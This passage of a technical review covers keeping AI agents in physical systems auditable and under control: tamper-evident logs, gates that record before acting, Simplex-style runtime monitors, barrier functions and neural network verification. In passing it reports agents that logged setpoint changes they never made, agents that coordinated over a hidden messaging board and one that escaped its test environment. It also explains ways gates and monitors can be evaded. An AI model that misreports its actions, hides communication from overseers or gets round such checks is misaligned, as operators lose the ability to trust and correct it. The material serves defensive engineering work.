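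A Merkle tree makes it cheaper to check a single entry. It combines the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one code, the root, remains. With the toy arithmetic, the first two entries give 10 (7 × 50 + 60 = 410) and the last two give 37 (7 × 55 + 52 = 437). Combining 10 and 37 gives a root of 07. (A real tree hashes each entry before it starts pairing.)

To prove that 60 was the second entry, the operator gives the auditor two numbers, 50 and 37. The auditor combines 50 with 60 to get 10, then 10 with 37 to get 07, which matches the root. If the operator claims the entry was 56, the same steps give 06 and then 79, which does not match the root.

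Each level of the tree has half as many codes as the level below it, so the tree for a log of a million entries has 20 levels. The proof that one command belongs to the log needs about 20 codes, or 640 bytes, and a plant could give a regulator that proof without handing over the other entries. With a plain chain, checking an early entry against the end could mean recomputing almost a million codes.

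These techniques are not new. *NovaFabric* (2026), another logging system for agents, traces the chain to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping and credits later researchers with efficient tree structures. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that identify websites, has since used such trees across the internet. *Mandato* (2026) applies the chain formula to agents and links each entry to the exact permissions that allowed the action. The cryptography is probably the most dependable part of these systems.

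### The Agent Flight Recorder tests

Agent Flight Recorder combines a chain with a tree. The prototype, about 1,500 lines of Python, stores most of the items listed above for each action. It groups entries into batches, builds a tree for each batch and links its root to the previous root. It then publishes a 32-byte code on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep. The entries' contents can stay encrypted, and the operator can release the key to one entry without exposing the others.

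Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 simulated events at ten positions. Plain logging revealed none of the tampering. The chain alone revealed edits and deletions at nine positions but missed those at the last event, because no later event followed it. Adding the tree revealed those too. Only the published codes revealed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of the log and shows them to different people.

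These results follow from the mathematics, so the test mainly shows that the software implements it correctly. It provides little evidence about whether attackers could exploit a weakness elsewhere, such as in how the keys are stored.

The full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds per event, compared with 20.3 for plain logging. It therefore added about 27 microseconds, not the 48 in the paper's headline figure, which is the total. Storage rose from 272 to 512 bytes per event. At that rate, a machine issuing 1,000 commands a second would fill about 44 gigabytes a day, which is inconvenient but manageable.

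The slowest events matter more to a control engineer. About one event in 100 took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software was closing a batch and signing its code. That delay wouldn't affect an agent that changes a setpoint every hour, but a controller that acts every millisecond would miss 30 turns if it had to wait, so this work has to happen separately from the control loop.

Publishing codes for 100,000 events, in batches of 100, would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum or $6,885 on Ethereum itself, at the prices the researchers assumed. A plant that issues few commands should publish its batches at set times, even if they are not full. All 61 commands in the Daejeon study would not have filled one batch of 100, and an intruder could have rewritten any of them before publication.

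A public blockchain also seems unnecessary for most plants. The operator and the regulator can agree in advance who will hold the codes, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a timestamping service or a shared log may then be cheaper and simpler. They didn't test their system against either.

The structured entries also made the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of which was relevant. A search of the labelled fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, and plain text search is a weak baseline, so the gain may not be as large in real investigations.

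### Writing the evidence before the command

Agent Flight Recorder watches but does not block. If the blockchain is unavailable, actions continue and the codes wait. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, makes recording a condition of acting:

1. The agent sends its proposed action to a gate outside the model.
2. The gate checks that it can reach the evidence store, and refuses the action if it can't.
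3. The gate writes an entry with the action, the agent's identity and permissions, the policy version, the parameters, the decision and a link to the previous entry.
4. Only then does the gate let the action proceed.

In one of Muruaga's tests, an agent tried to act while the record store was down, and the gate refused. Recording is therefore part of the audit that takes place before an action. The Daejeon gate wrote a value to the plant, read it back and then logged it, so a crash between the write and the logging could have left a change with no entry. Muruaga's gate logs first, so a crash could instead leave an entry with no change. This error is much safer because an investigator knows where to look.

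*Janus* (2026) uses the same order, and its developers tested it by killing the process that writes the log. An auditor with the signed log and one public key can also recompute each of the gate's decisions offline. This is a stronger check than reading the verdicts because it would expose a gate that misapplied its own rules. But Janus cannot detect a logger that an attacker controls, and Muruaga assumes that no attacker can compromise the store.

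An entry written before an action cannot include the action's effect, so the gate needs to write a second entry after it has measured the result. Someone needs to follow up any first entry that has no matching second entry.

The delay is also uncertain. Muruaga reports that 99% of authorisation checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds on an otherwise idle laptop-class processor, but this excludes the time to write to the evidence store. Writing to a store on another computer could easily take longer than the check.

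The more serious drawback is that a logging fault can now stop the machine from receiving commands. In a plant, waiting is usually safe, because the inner loop keeps using the old setpoint when an agent can't change it. An aircraft's flight computers, however, must keep moving the elevators even when a disk is full. Winfield and colleagues, unlike Muruaga, required the recorder to be passive, which is the right choice for a machine that must keep acting. A plant that uses the stricter rule has to exempt its shutdown system from it.

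### Intact records that are false or incomplete

A hash chain protects false entries as well as true ones. On Flight 72, a faulty unit marked false readings as valid, and a chain would have preserved them. In Daejeon, agents reported setpoint changes they had never made. Signatures would have shown who made the reports, but not whether they were true.

A measurement from an independent sensor is the best check against a false entry. Reading the setpoint back from the controller shows that the controller received the command, and a separate humidity sensor shows whether the air changed. Each extra sensor costs money to buy, calibrate and maintain, and somebody has to decide what the machine should do when two sensors disagree. Sensors of the same design can also fail for the same reason (a common-mode failure), so a second one may add less protection than expected for its price.

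Omissions are harder to find because there is no altered entry to detect. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a preprint whose researchers inserted 28 omissions and false entries into agents' records. A hash chain over the log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. The sample is small and the account is second-hand, but the result is in the expected direction, since an outside log gives the auditor something to compare with the agent's version.

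Muruaga calls his trail complete because every executed action has an entry. That holds only if every command has to pass through the gate, which security engineers call complete mediation. The plant therefore has to close or monitor every other route to the controller, including the maintenance ports and remote logins that its staff use for good reasons. It then depends on one gate, which needs a backup and becomes an attractive target.

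Bindschaedler and colleagues don't claim that their recorder captures every action. It misses any action that bypasses it, and the record doesn't reveal when an event is missing from within a batch. They suggest running the gate on protected hardware that lets outsiders verify which software is running. They have not built this version, which would make a bypass harder, though someone with a stolen hardware key could defeat the protection. Meanwhile, a plant can compare the gate's log with the controller's own history. A setpoint change that appears only in the controller's history must have come by another route. The comparison requires a second log and regular staff time, but no new cryptography.

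Machines can also communicate through channels that nobody records. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude such channels from their guarantees. OpenAI's agents used one, a secret messaging board, during the Hugging Face attack. A gate on each agent would still record its individual commands, but an investigator might not see that several of them belonged to one plan. Cutting the agents' other network connections reduces the problem, but it also removes tools and information that they may need.

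Even a full and accurate record cannot prevent harm if nobody reads it in time, as happened with the logs of the Medicare intrusion. Bengio and colleagues recommend that organisations deploying agents set up automatic alerts on audit data, but give no cost figures. Much of the cost is probably from false alarms and the staff needed to answer them. An alert built on the text search described above would have produced 78 false alarms for each real one, and Knight Capital's staff failed to act even on genuine warnings. Labelled fields allow narrower alerts, such as one triggered only when an agent reaches its cumulative limit.

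Alerts also need testing. The EnvOS method tests its evaluation software with both sound and deliberately corrupted records, to see whether it flags only the corrupted ones. A plant could similarly add marked test entries to its log and time how long its staff take to respond.

Logs can contain confidential inputs and details of how to operate the plant, so recording more also gives a thief more to steal. Bengio and colleagues note that logs therefore need their own protection. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends records that are tamper-evident enough for audit but small enough to protect privacy, with different views for users, developers, auditors and the people affected. Smaller records and restricted views limit the damage from a leak, but an auditor with a restricted view may miss a connection that the full record would show.

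### Joining the logs of different organisations

The Singapore Consensus defines auditability as the principle that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, during execution and afterwards. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the Consensus, so it is a fair guide to what specialists currently consider good practice, but it is not evidence that the practice works.

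Bengio and colleagues make developers responsible for building the logging system, and the organisations that deploy agents responsible for configuring it, protecting the logs and monitoring them. When several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration layer (the software that assigns their tasks) has to keep the records consistent across agents and organisations.

This can work when a plant and its contractor use the same orchestration software. But OpenAI shared no such software with Hugging Face or the Australian agency, so nobody was responsible for matching their records.

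Agent Flight Recorder describes a way to connect such logs when both sides cooperate. Suppose a contractor's agent asks a plant's agent to change a setpoint. The request carries the hash of the contractor's own log entry and a signed statement of the authority the contractor has delegated. The plant's agent stores both in its record. After an accident, an investigator asks the contractor for the original entry and checks whether it produces the same hash. The check fails if the contractor has altered the entry. If the contractor has lost it, the plant can still show that it received the request, but no one can recover the entry from its hash.

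Signatures can also help when the receiving organisation has no prior arrangement with the agent's operator. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing web requests, so a website can verify where they came from. A site that logs these signatures could contact the right company at once. However, requests are signed only if the agent sends them through the route that adds the signature, and an agent that has broken out of its test environment may well no longer be using that route.

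Both organisations also have to keep their logs long enough to investigate incidents discovered late, whatever minimum the law sets. The Australian agency first heard of the Medicare intrusion 83 days after it happened. If the agency's system had overwritten its logs after 60 days, as a recorder with little memory could, the agency would have had only OpenAI's account of what the agent did.

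## How can a simple trusted controller stop a more capable one in time?

Records help people explain a bad command, but only a gate can stop one, and it must act while there is still time to prevent harm. That time depends mostly on the physics of the machine. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 6 m/s². At constant braking, its stopping distance is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, or about 33 m. An automatic check that takes 0.05 seconds adds 1 m of travel before the brakes come on, while a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react adds 30 m.

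If an obstacle is 34.3 m away, the automatic check can stop the car just in time. A person who starts to react at the same moment will hit the obstacle at about 18.7 m/s, having barely slowed down.

A faster check would not help much, though, since halving the 0.05 seconds saves only half a metre. It matters more that the gate acts well before the car breaks any rule.

### The edge of the recoverable set

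With 25 m left at 20 m/s, the car has not hit anything, but it can no longer brake in time. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) describes such cases using three sets of states. The safe set, S, contains every state that breaks no rule. The recoverable set, R, contains the states from which the fallback controller can still keep the machine in S. The trigger set, T, contains the states in which the monitor lets the capable controller keep control. T lies inside R, which lies inside S.

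If the fallback takes over in state x₀ and x(t) is the state t seconds later, then

R = { x₀ : x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ 0 }

For the car, the state consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. S is d ≥ 0, and R is d ≥ v²/(2a). T has to be smaller than R by enough to allow for whatever can happen before the brakes act, including the metre travelled during the check and the effect of the capable controller's last command. If the car can accelerate at 3 m/s², it may reach 20.15 m/s during the 0.05-second check and need another half metre to stop.

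*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. The fallback must avoid the accident and also bring the machine back to a region near normal operation, whatever values the uncertain conditions take.

The recoverable set depends on the fallback as much as on the machine. If the car could brake at only 3 m/s², the edge of R at 20 m/s would move from 33 m to 67 m. Al-Eryani calls it a common error to treat R and S as the same set, because a monitor that waits for the edge of S may switch too late for the fallback to help.

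Engineers can rarely calculate R exactly for a real machine, so they look for a smaller set that they can prove is inside R. If this set is much too small, the gate will interrupt the capable controller unnecessarily. If part of the set lies outside R, the gate will sometimes switch too late.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some monitors watch a program step by step and can only halt it. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that such monitors can enforce rules of the form "this bad thing never happens", which computer scientists call safety properties, but not rules of the form "this good thing eventually happens".

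A monitor can judge only what a program has done so far. Suppose the rule says that the program must eventually empty a tank. However long the program has waited, it might still empty the tank later, so the monitor never has grounds to halt it. Halting it would also guarantee that the tank stays full. A ten-minute deadline would let the monitor detect the failure, but stopping the program at the deadline still wouldn't empty the tank.

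Unlike a halted program, a car whose controller is halted at 20 m/s keeps moving, so the gate on a physical machine must replace the commands it refuses. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) showed in *Edit Automata* that monitors able to insert and suppress actions can enforce more rules than monitors that only halt. A fallback controller inserts actions in this sense. The gate's rule must also change from "the car never hits anything" to "the car never leaves the recoverable set", because the gate can still prevent a violation of the second rule.

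### The Simplex architecture

Sha (2001), in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, described the best-known design for such a gate, the Simplex architecture. It works as follows:

1. Engineers build a fallback controller simple enough to verify, and find a recoverable set for it.
2. In each cycle, the sensors supply the machine's state and the capable controller proposes a command.
3. A monitor predicts the state that the command would produce by the next check.
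4. If the predicted state is in the recoverable set, the command goes through. If not, the fallback controller takes over.
5. When the fallback has brought the machine well inside the set, the monitor can hand control back.

Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose flight computers had a new, sophisticated controller and a secondary one that used the 747's control laws. Those laws could be trusted as a fallback because they had been in service for years.

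Simplex avoids much of Bainbridge's problem because the monitor only has to check whether the fallback could still recover after the capable controller's decision. It doesn't have to assess whether the decision is good, which may be impossible for anyone.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) applies the design to a neural network that balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. The network has 769 adjustable parameters, and the team trained it in simulation. The state x consists of two angles and two angular velocities. The approximate recoverable set is an ellipsoid containing the states for which xᵀPx < 1, where P is a fixed table of 16 numbers that the team calculated for the fallback controller. The monitor calculates xᵀPx every 2 milliseconds. It switches to the fallback when the value reaches 1 and back to the network when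 the value falls below 0.1. The gap between the two thresholds stops the controllers from alternating rapidly.

The calculation took at most 0.38 microseconds. Sending the state to the network and getting an answer took up to 3.98 milliseconds, which only just fits the 4-millisecond control cycle. The monitor therefore also treats a late answer as a fault, even if its content is good. When the team pushed the pendulum hard, the network began to lose control of it, and the fallback took over and restored its balance.

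Nesti and colleagues left out the prediction in step 3, although they acknowledge that a guarantee requires it. They had little computing time to spare, and their ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable set. In their tests, they never saw a command carry the pendulum past the point of recovery. That is reassuring about one pendulum, but without the prediction, the system lacks the guarantee that usually justifies Simplex.

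### Three other ways to build the gate

Simplex requires a recoverable set before the machine starts work. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement by checking a complete plan in every cycle. For the car, the plan might be to carry out the new command for 0.05 seconds and then brake for 3.4 seconds. If a simulation of the plan ends without a collision, the gate admits the command and stores the braking part. If the simulation fails or takes too long, the gate uses the braking plan from the previous cycle, which it has already checked, so nobody has to verify the fallback in advance. The drawback is the amount of computing in each cycle, and Jäger and colleagues warn that small onboard computers may miss their deadlines.

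Shielding works out the safe actions in advance, so the gate only has to look them up. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) presents the method for policies that a machine learns by trial and error. The paper describes the machine by a finite number of states and treats its surroundings as an opponent in a game. A program works backwards from the forbidden states and removes every action that would let the opponent force a violation, which leaves a table of permitted actions for each state. The table can also keep the policy from trying unsafe actions while it is still learning. However, the table grows very quickly as variables are added. With ten levels per variable, six variables make a million states and twelve make a trillion.

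A control barrier function replaces the table with a formula. Engineers choose a function h(x) that is positive where the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The gate admits a command only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where dh/dt is the rate at which h would change under the command and α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and may not fall at all. When a command fails the test, the gate usually substitutes the closest command that passes, so it corrects the capable controller without replacing it.

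Suppose a controller can set a car's speed u directly, and the car must stay at least 2 m from a wall. If d is the distance to the wall in metres and h = d − 2, driving towards the wall reduces h at the rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ α(d − 2). If α is 0.5 per second, the car may travel at 20 m/s when it is 42 m away, at 5 m/s when it is 12 m away, and not at all at 2 m. If the controller requests 8 m/s at 12 m, the limit reduces the speed to 5 m/s.

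This simple version ignores the limits of the brakes. To follow the speed limit down from 20 m/s, the car would have to slow at 0.5 × 20 = 10 m/s², but its brakes can manage only 6 m/s². Lowering α to 0.3 solves the problem, but the limit then takes effect 67 m before the 2 m line, twice the distance the car needs to stop. A function that includes the braking distance, such as h = d − 2 − v²/2a, would waste less space. Jäger and colleagues say that finding a valid function for complicated machines with limited actuators is an open problem. They add that corrections near the boundary can switch on and off so fast that they wear out the actuators.

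Blending the two controllers' commands gives smoother motion than switching, but it can produce a command that neither controller would have chosen. If one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands can steer the machine straight into it.

### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The US Air Force has used a similar gate on F-16 fighters since 2014. Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they have passed out in a tight turn or become disoriented. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System needs to act without the pilot. It combines the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and keeps predicting the path of one recovery manoeuvre, in which the aircraft rolls upright and pulls up at about 5 g. When that path is about to come too close to the ground, the system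 flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot.

In 2016, a student pilot passed out during a training flight and the aircraft went into a steep dive. The system began the recovery while the instructor, in another aircraft, was radioing the student to pull up. By July 2019, Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and the count has risen since.

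The manufacturer has an interest in a high count of saves, but flight data can show where each aircraft was heading, so the saves are fairly convincing. A full assessment would also need to count the crashes the system failed to prevent and the recoveries that weren't needed. The system's task is easier than most because the ground doesn't move, engineers know how an F-16 responds, and there is almost always room to climb. The system's record supports switching control at the last recoverable moment, but it provides no direct evidence about supervising learned controllers, because the controller it overrides is a person.

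Its developers ranked their aims in this order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots can switch the system off, and they would have done so if it had kept interrupting their low-level flying.

### Computing the fallback region during operation

A recoverable set that has to cover every condition will be small. Jäger and colleagues tried to enlarge it for a wheeled delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path. Sharp bends are harder to recover on than gentle ones, so the researchers divided the possible curvatures into narrow ranges. For each range, they calculated in advance the positions and headings from which a fallback controller could return to the path without straying more than 1 m. The calculations took about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback.

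While moving, the robot estimates the curvature of the path ahead and uses only the results for the curvatures it is about to meet, so a sharp bend on another street no longer restricts it. Over 81,749 control cycles of 50 milliseconds each, the check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most.

In simulations that used the same equations as the proof, the design worked as intended. Jäger and colleagues reversed the capable controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs, and the robot never strayed more than 0.982 m, even though the monitor looked only one cycle ahead. They then injected similar faults on the real robot, with two versions of the fallback, used separately and together, on circular paths of three curvatures. Adding up their results gives these totals:

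| How far ahead the monitor predicted | Times the fallback took over | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.68 m |

The proof was sound for its equations, but they left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond. Looking further ahead made up for this, and the team found the necessary distance by experiment. The real robot's safety therefore depends on both the proof and a margin that worked in tests, so the guarantee is weaker than the proof alone would suggest.

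All three violations at 0.5 seconds happened when the robot could use both versions of the fallback. The second version was meant to give the capable controller more freedom. In simulation, the robot could drift up to 0.706 m before the monitor intervened when both versions were available, compared with 0.601 or 0.656 m with only one. On the real robot, some of that extra freedom seems to have come at the expense of the safety margin.

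Finally, the team tested a neural network as the controller on an urban test track, with the monitor predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. In three runs, the largest deviation was 0.41 m, and the fallback took over about once per run, for roughly a second. These runs show that the parts work together, but three are far too few to estimate how often they fail.

### Can the safety argument rest on the gate alone?

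Developers replace learned controllers often, and proofs about large neural networks are still impractical. It would therefore help greatly if engineers could verify the gate and the fallback once and then change the capable controller freely. Partly for this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Simplex layer beneath machines that use language models and other large general-purpose models. The paper is a research agenda and does not test the idea.

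Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out mathematically when the safety argument survives a change of controller. It does so if three conditions hold:

- The set of commands that the gate would admit contains no unsafe command.
- The controller cannot reach the actuators except through the gate.
- Engineers have verified that the fallback can recover after any admitted command.

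A gate that tests proposals one at a time can easily fail the first condition. Suppose its test wrongly admits 5% of unsafe commands, and a controller keeps proposing different ones until one passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe command passes within k tries is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or about 40% after ten tries and 92% after fifty. This can happen without any malicious intent, because planners routinely try again after a refusal, as the Daejeon agents did. Their gate was less exposed because it used fixed limits, which reject a value outside the permitted range every time.

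The solution that Wan and colleagues recommend is to work out the whole set of safe commands before looking at any proposal. If a sensor puts an obstacle 50 m away with an error of up to 3 m, the gate admits only commands that are safe at every distance from 47 to 53 m. The controller can then try as often as it likes. Over a whole period of operation, the risk is at most

Γ + Σε + η

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range the gate allows for. Each ε is the probability of an error in one calculation of the safe set, and η is the risk that remains after verifying the fallback. The capable controller does not appear in the formula, so replacing it leaves the bound unchanged.

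Small errors add up quickly when the gate checks 20 commands a second. An ε of one in a million would contribute up to 7% over an hour. Wan and colleagues therefore want the calculation to be deterministic, which makes ε zero and leaves only the uncertainty in the sensors and the proof. Sensor errors add up as well. If a gate tracks 13 quantities and each has an independent 95% chance of being within its stated range, all 13 are within range only 51% of the time.

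The bound also requires Γ to hold for every possible controller, which is hard to ensure. If engineers measure sensor errors while one controller drives, they measure them only in the places and at the speeds that controller chooses. A replacement that drives closer to walls may encounter larger errors, and the safety argument would then fail even though the gate is unchanged. The argument can also fail if the gate skips its check whenever the controller reports high confidence, because an overconfident controller can then avoid the check.

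The safety argument can still hold when engineers replace the controller, but it depends on the sensors, the fallback and the model of the machine as well as the gate. After the replacement, engineers should at least check that the sensors still perform as assumed in the new conditions. They will also want to know how often the fallback takes over, since a poor controller may keep the machine from doing useful work even if a perfect gate keeps it safe.

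### What the gate must be able to observe

Sometimes a safe state and a dangerous one look the same to the sensors. Suppose the car can brake at 6 m/s² on a dry road but only at 3 m/s² on a wet one. With an obstacle 50 m ahead, it can safely hold 20 m/s a little longer if the road is dry, but on a wet road it can no longer stop in time. Wan and colleagues proved that every gate in this position must satisfy

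A + B + δ ≥ 1

Here A is the probability of admitting an unsafe command on the wet road, B is the probability of refusing the harmless command on the dry road, and δ measures how well the sensors distinguish the two roads, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). If the gate lets the car continue on 95% of dry roads, it will also let the car continue on at least 95% of wet roads when δ is 0, and on at least 65% when δ is 0.3.

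A better algorithm cannot solve this problem, but the designers can keep the car off wet roads, have the gate treat every road as wet, or add a sensor that measures grip. If the gate treats every road as wet, it has to start braking at 67 m in all weather.

False sensor readings make the gate's task harder. Al-Eryani asked how many sensor channels an attacker could control before a gate could no longer determine whether the machine was safe. If up to q channels may give false readings, the gate must be able to determine the safety-relevant part of the state from the channels that remain after any 2q are removed. Three sensors that measure the same distance meet this condition for one false reading. If they read 50, 50 and 20 m, the gate can reject the 20. With two sensors, as in Boeing's revised MCAS, it cannot identify the false reading.

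In a simulated mobile phone network with six cells and eight measurement channels, a gate could tolerate one false channel if it had to track the load on every cell, but three if it had to track only the total load. Engineers can therefore make a gate more robust by having it track only what safety depends on. The full guarantee holds for a linear model with noise-free measurements, so real networks would fall somewhat short of it.

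Al-Eryani also showed that a gate that reads only the agents' messages can fail if even one agent is dishonest, because it has no independent measurement to check their claims. The false reports at Daejeon would have misled such a gate even without an attacker.

Even when a gate has enough good sensors, an attacker who can push the machine towards the edge of the trigger set can force the fallback to take over at will. This keeps the machine safe but stops it from doing its job.

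### Over-cautious switching

False alarms can also make a gate interrupt a machine too often, even without an attack. If a gate checks 20 of a car's commands each second and raises a false alarm once in a million checks, the car will brake needlessly about once every 14 hours of driving. On a busy road, that braking could cause the kind of collision the gate is meant to prevent.

Designers sometimes respond by shrinking the safety margin. In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a rover that slowed and then stopped as it approached an obstacle. It stopped for a cardboard box thrown in front of it and completed its course when a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands. But the corridor was only about 2 m wide, so the team kept the safety distances at the sides small to avoid frequent false stops. This was reasonable because the network normally drives the rover at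 no more than 1 m/s, but the smaller margin would have to be justified again for higher speeds.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives a verified safety layer more information to reduce false stops. In an earlier design, Perception Simplex, this layer detected obstacles with a laser scanner and braked to a full stop if the learned driving system had missed one, but it could not tell which lane an obstacle was in. In the new design, the layer uses the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. It still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but only releases the throttle for one in the next lane.

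The team ran 60 simulations, ten for each combination of three systems and two situations, and made the learned system miss a stationary obstacle every time. When the obstacle was in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed in all ten runs, while neither design with a safety layer crashed at all. When the obstacle was in the next lane, none of the three crashed, but the extra caution of the safety layers kept the car from finishing some runs. The learned system alone finished the route all ten times, the new design seven times and Perception Simplex once. The new design was also slower, at 15.1 seconds compared with about 10.5 for the learned system alone.

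The improvement depends on correct lane detection, which Bansal and colleagues assume. They argue that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, and that a safety layer may use a learned component if that component and the obstacle detector do not depend on each other. But both use the same camera and laser data, so glare or a dirty sensor could make both fail at once, a common-mode failure. The team's formulas show that the new design is riskier than the old one when this happens. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident 20% of the time by itself, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time if nothing intervenes, and a lane fault disables the safety layer half the time. When both faults occur, the risk of an accident is 20% with Perception Simplex, 56% with the new design and 92% with no safety layer. Whether the improvement is worth this added risk depends on how often the two faults coincide,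 which the simulations did not measure.

The safety layer can also pass information the other way, telling the driving system about a missed obstacle early enough for it to plan a new route. When Bansal and colleagues tested this in a different simulator with an obstacle in the car's lane, the car completed 29 of 39 runs instead of ending in an emergency stop. This method seems less risky because the safety layer still checks the new plan and does not rely on anything the learned system produces.

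### Machines that cannot simply stop

Braking is a good fallback for a car because a stationary car is usually safe, although not in the fast lane of a motorway. The Synergistic Simplex guarantee covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, but not a lorry approaching from behind. Neither an aircraft nor the pendulum has an equivalent of stopping, so the pendulum's fallback has to keep balancing it for as long as the network is out of action.

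For such machines, the fallback has to be a complete controller that can keep running until people have dealt with the problem. Whether a state is recoverable then depends partly on how much time is left. Suppose an aircraft has two hours of fuel left and the nearest usable runway is 90 minutes away. If the fallback can only hold the aircraft level, someone else has to turn it towards the runway within half an hour. After that, it can't reach a runway before the fuel runs out, even though it is still flying normally. A chemical reactor that produces its own heat is similar, because it still needs cooling after the feed is shut off.

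The fallback also needs enough physical strength. Suppose a machine's deviation from its target grows by 8% in each cycle and must never exceed 1. A fallback that can push back by 0.05 per cycle can recover only from deviations below 0.625, because beyond that point the deviation grows faster than the fallback can reduce it. With a strength of just over 0.08, it can recover from anywhere in the safe range. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more control over the actuators than the controller it replaces, since otherwise it may be unable to undo that controller's actions.

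The hardest case is a machine that only the capable controller can keep stable, perhaps because its owners bought that controller to run closer to the limits. The simple controller's recoverable set may then be tiny or empty, so even a perfect gate may have no working fallback. The owners can restrict the machine to conditions a simpler controller can handle, losing some of the benefit they paid for, or install stronger actuators. If neither is possible and a failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge's advice not to build the process also applies.

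## How much can proof and testing show before a controller is switched on?

A gate needs a working fallback, which some machines lack. Engineers need strong evidence before switching on the controllers of those machines, or the fallback controllers themselves. They can try to prove that a controller behaves correctly for every input in some range, or run it for a long time and count its failures.

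### A collision-avoidance network

Researchers often try out proof methods on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses data about its own aircraft and a nearby one to issue one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that need less than 3 MB.

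A program can check every entry in a table, but a network gives an answer for every point in a continuous range. Even 1.5 million simulated encounters, the number used in earlier certification work, could miss a bad input between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) therefore set out to prove properties of the networks. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and five outputs, which are scores for the advisories. The system selects the advisory with the lowest score.

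One of their ten properties says that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the network must not advise "clear of conflict". For a solver, they wrote it as bounds:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | Within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of straight ahead |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's | At least 3.10 radians, so nearly opposite |
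| Aircraft's speed | At least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder's speed | At least 960 feet per second |
| Required output | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score |

The first five rows define a box of possible inputs. The solver searches the box for an input that breaks the rule in the last row. Any such input is a counterexample that engineers can study. If the solver can show that none exists, the rule holds at every point in the box.

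### How a solver splits the cases

Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. The difficulty comes from this bend at zero, because the rest of the network is linear arithmetic, which solvers handle well.

Take a network with one input x, two hidden units a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and the output y = a + b. Suppose x lies between −1 and 2, and we want to prove that y never exceeds 2. A quick estimate says that a is at most 2 and b at most 1, so y is at most 3. That is too loose, because a and b can't both be large at once. The solver therefore considers each combination of units separately:

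| Case | Possible inputs | Output | Largest output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a on, b off | 0 to 2 | x | 2 |
| a off, b on | −1 to 0 | −x | 1 |
| Both on | 0 only | 0 | 0 |
| Both off | 0 only | 0 | 0 |

No case exceeds 2, so the proof is complete. If the limit had been 1.5, the first case would have contained a counterexample, such as x = 1.8.

Two units give four cases, but 300 units give 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, delays splitting units into separate on and off cases. It starts from a trial solution that may break the on-off rule at some units, repairs those units one at a time, and splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values of other units. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, and every known method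 still takes exponential time in the worst case.

Reluplex took just under eight hours of computing to prove that the head-on property held for all 42 networks tested. Of the 171 combinations of property and network tried across all ten properties, it proved 130, found counterexamples for 36 and ran out of time on five. The solved cases took about ten days in total, including 50 hours for one case that concerned a distant intruder.

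One counterexample from the solver showed a network disagreeing with the lookup table, but simulations had already revealed that discrepancy. The solver's main contribution was the 130 proofs, which no number of simulations could have supplied.

### What the tools could prove by 2026

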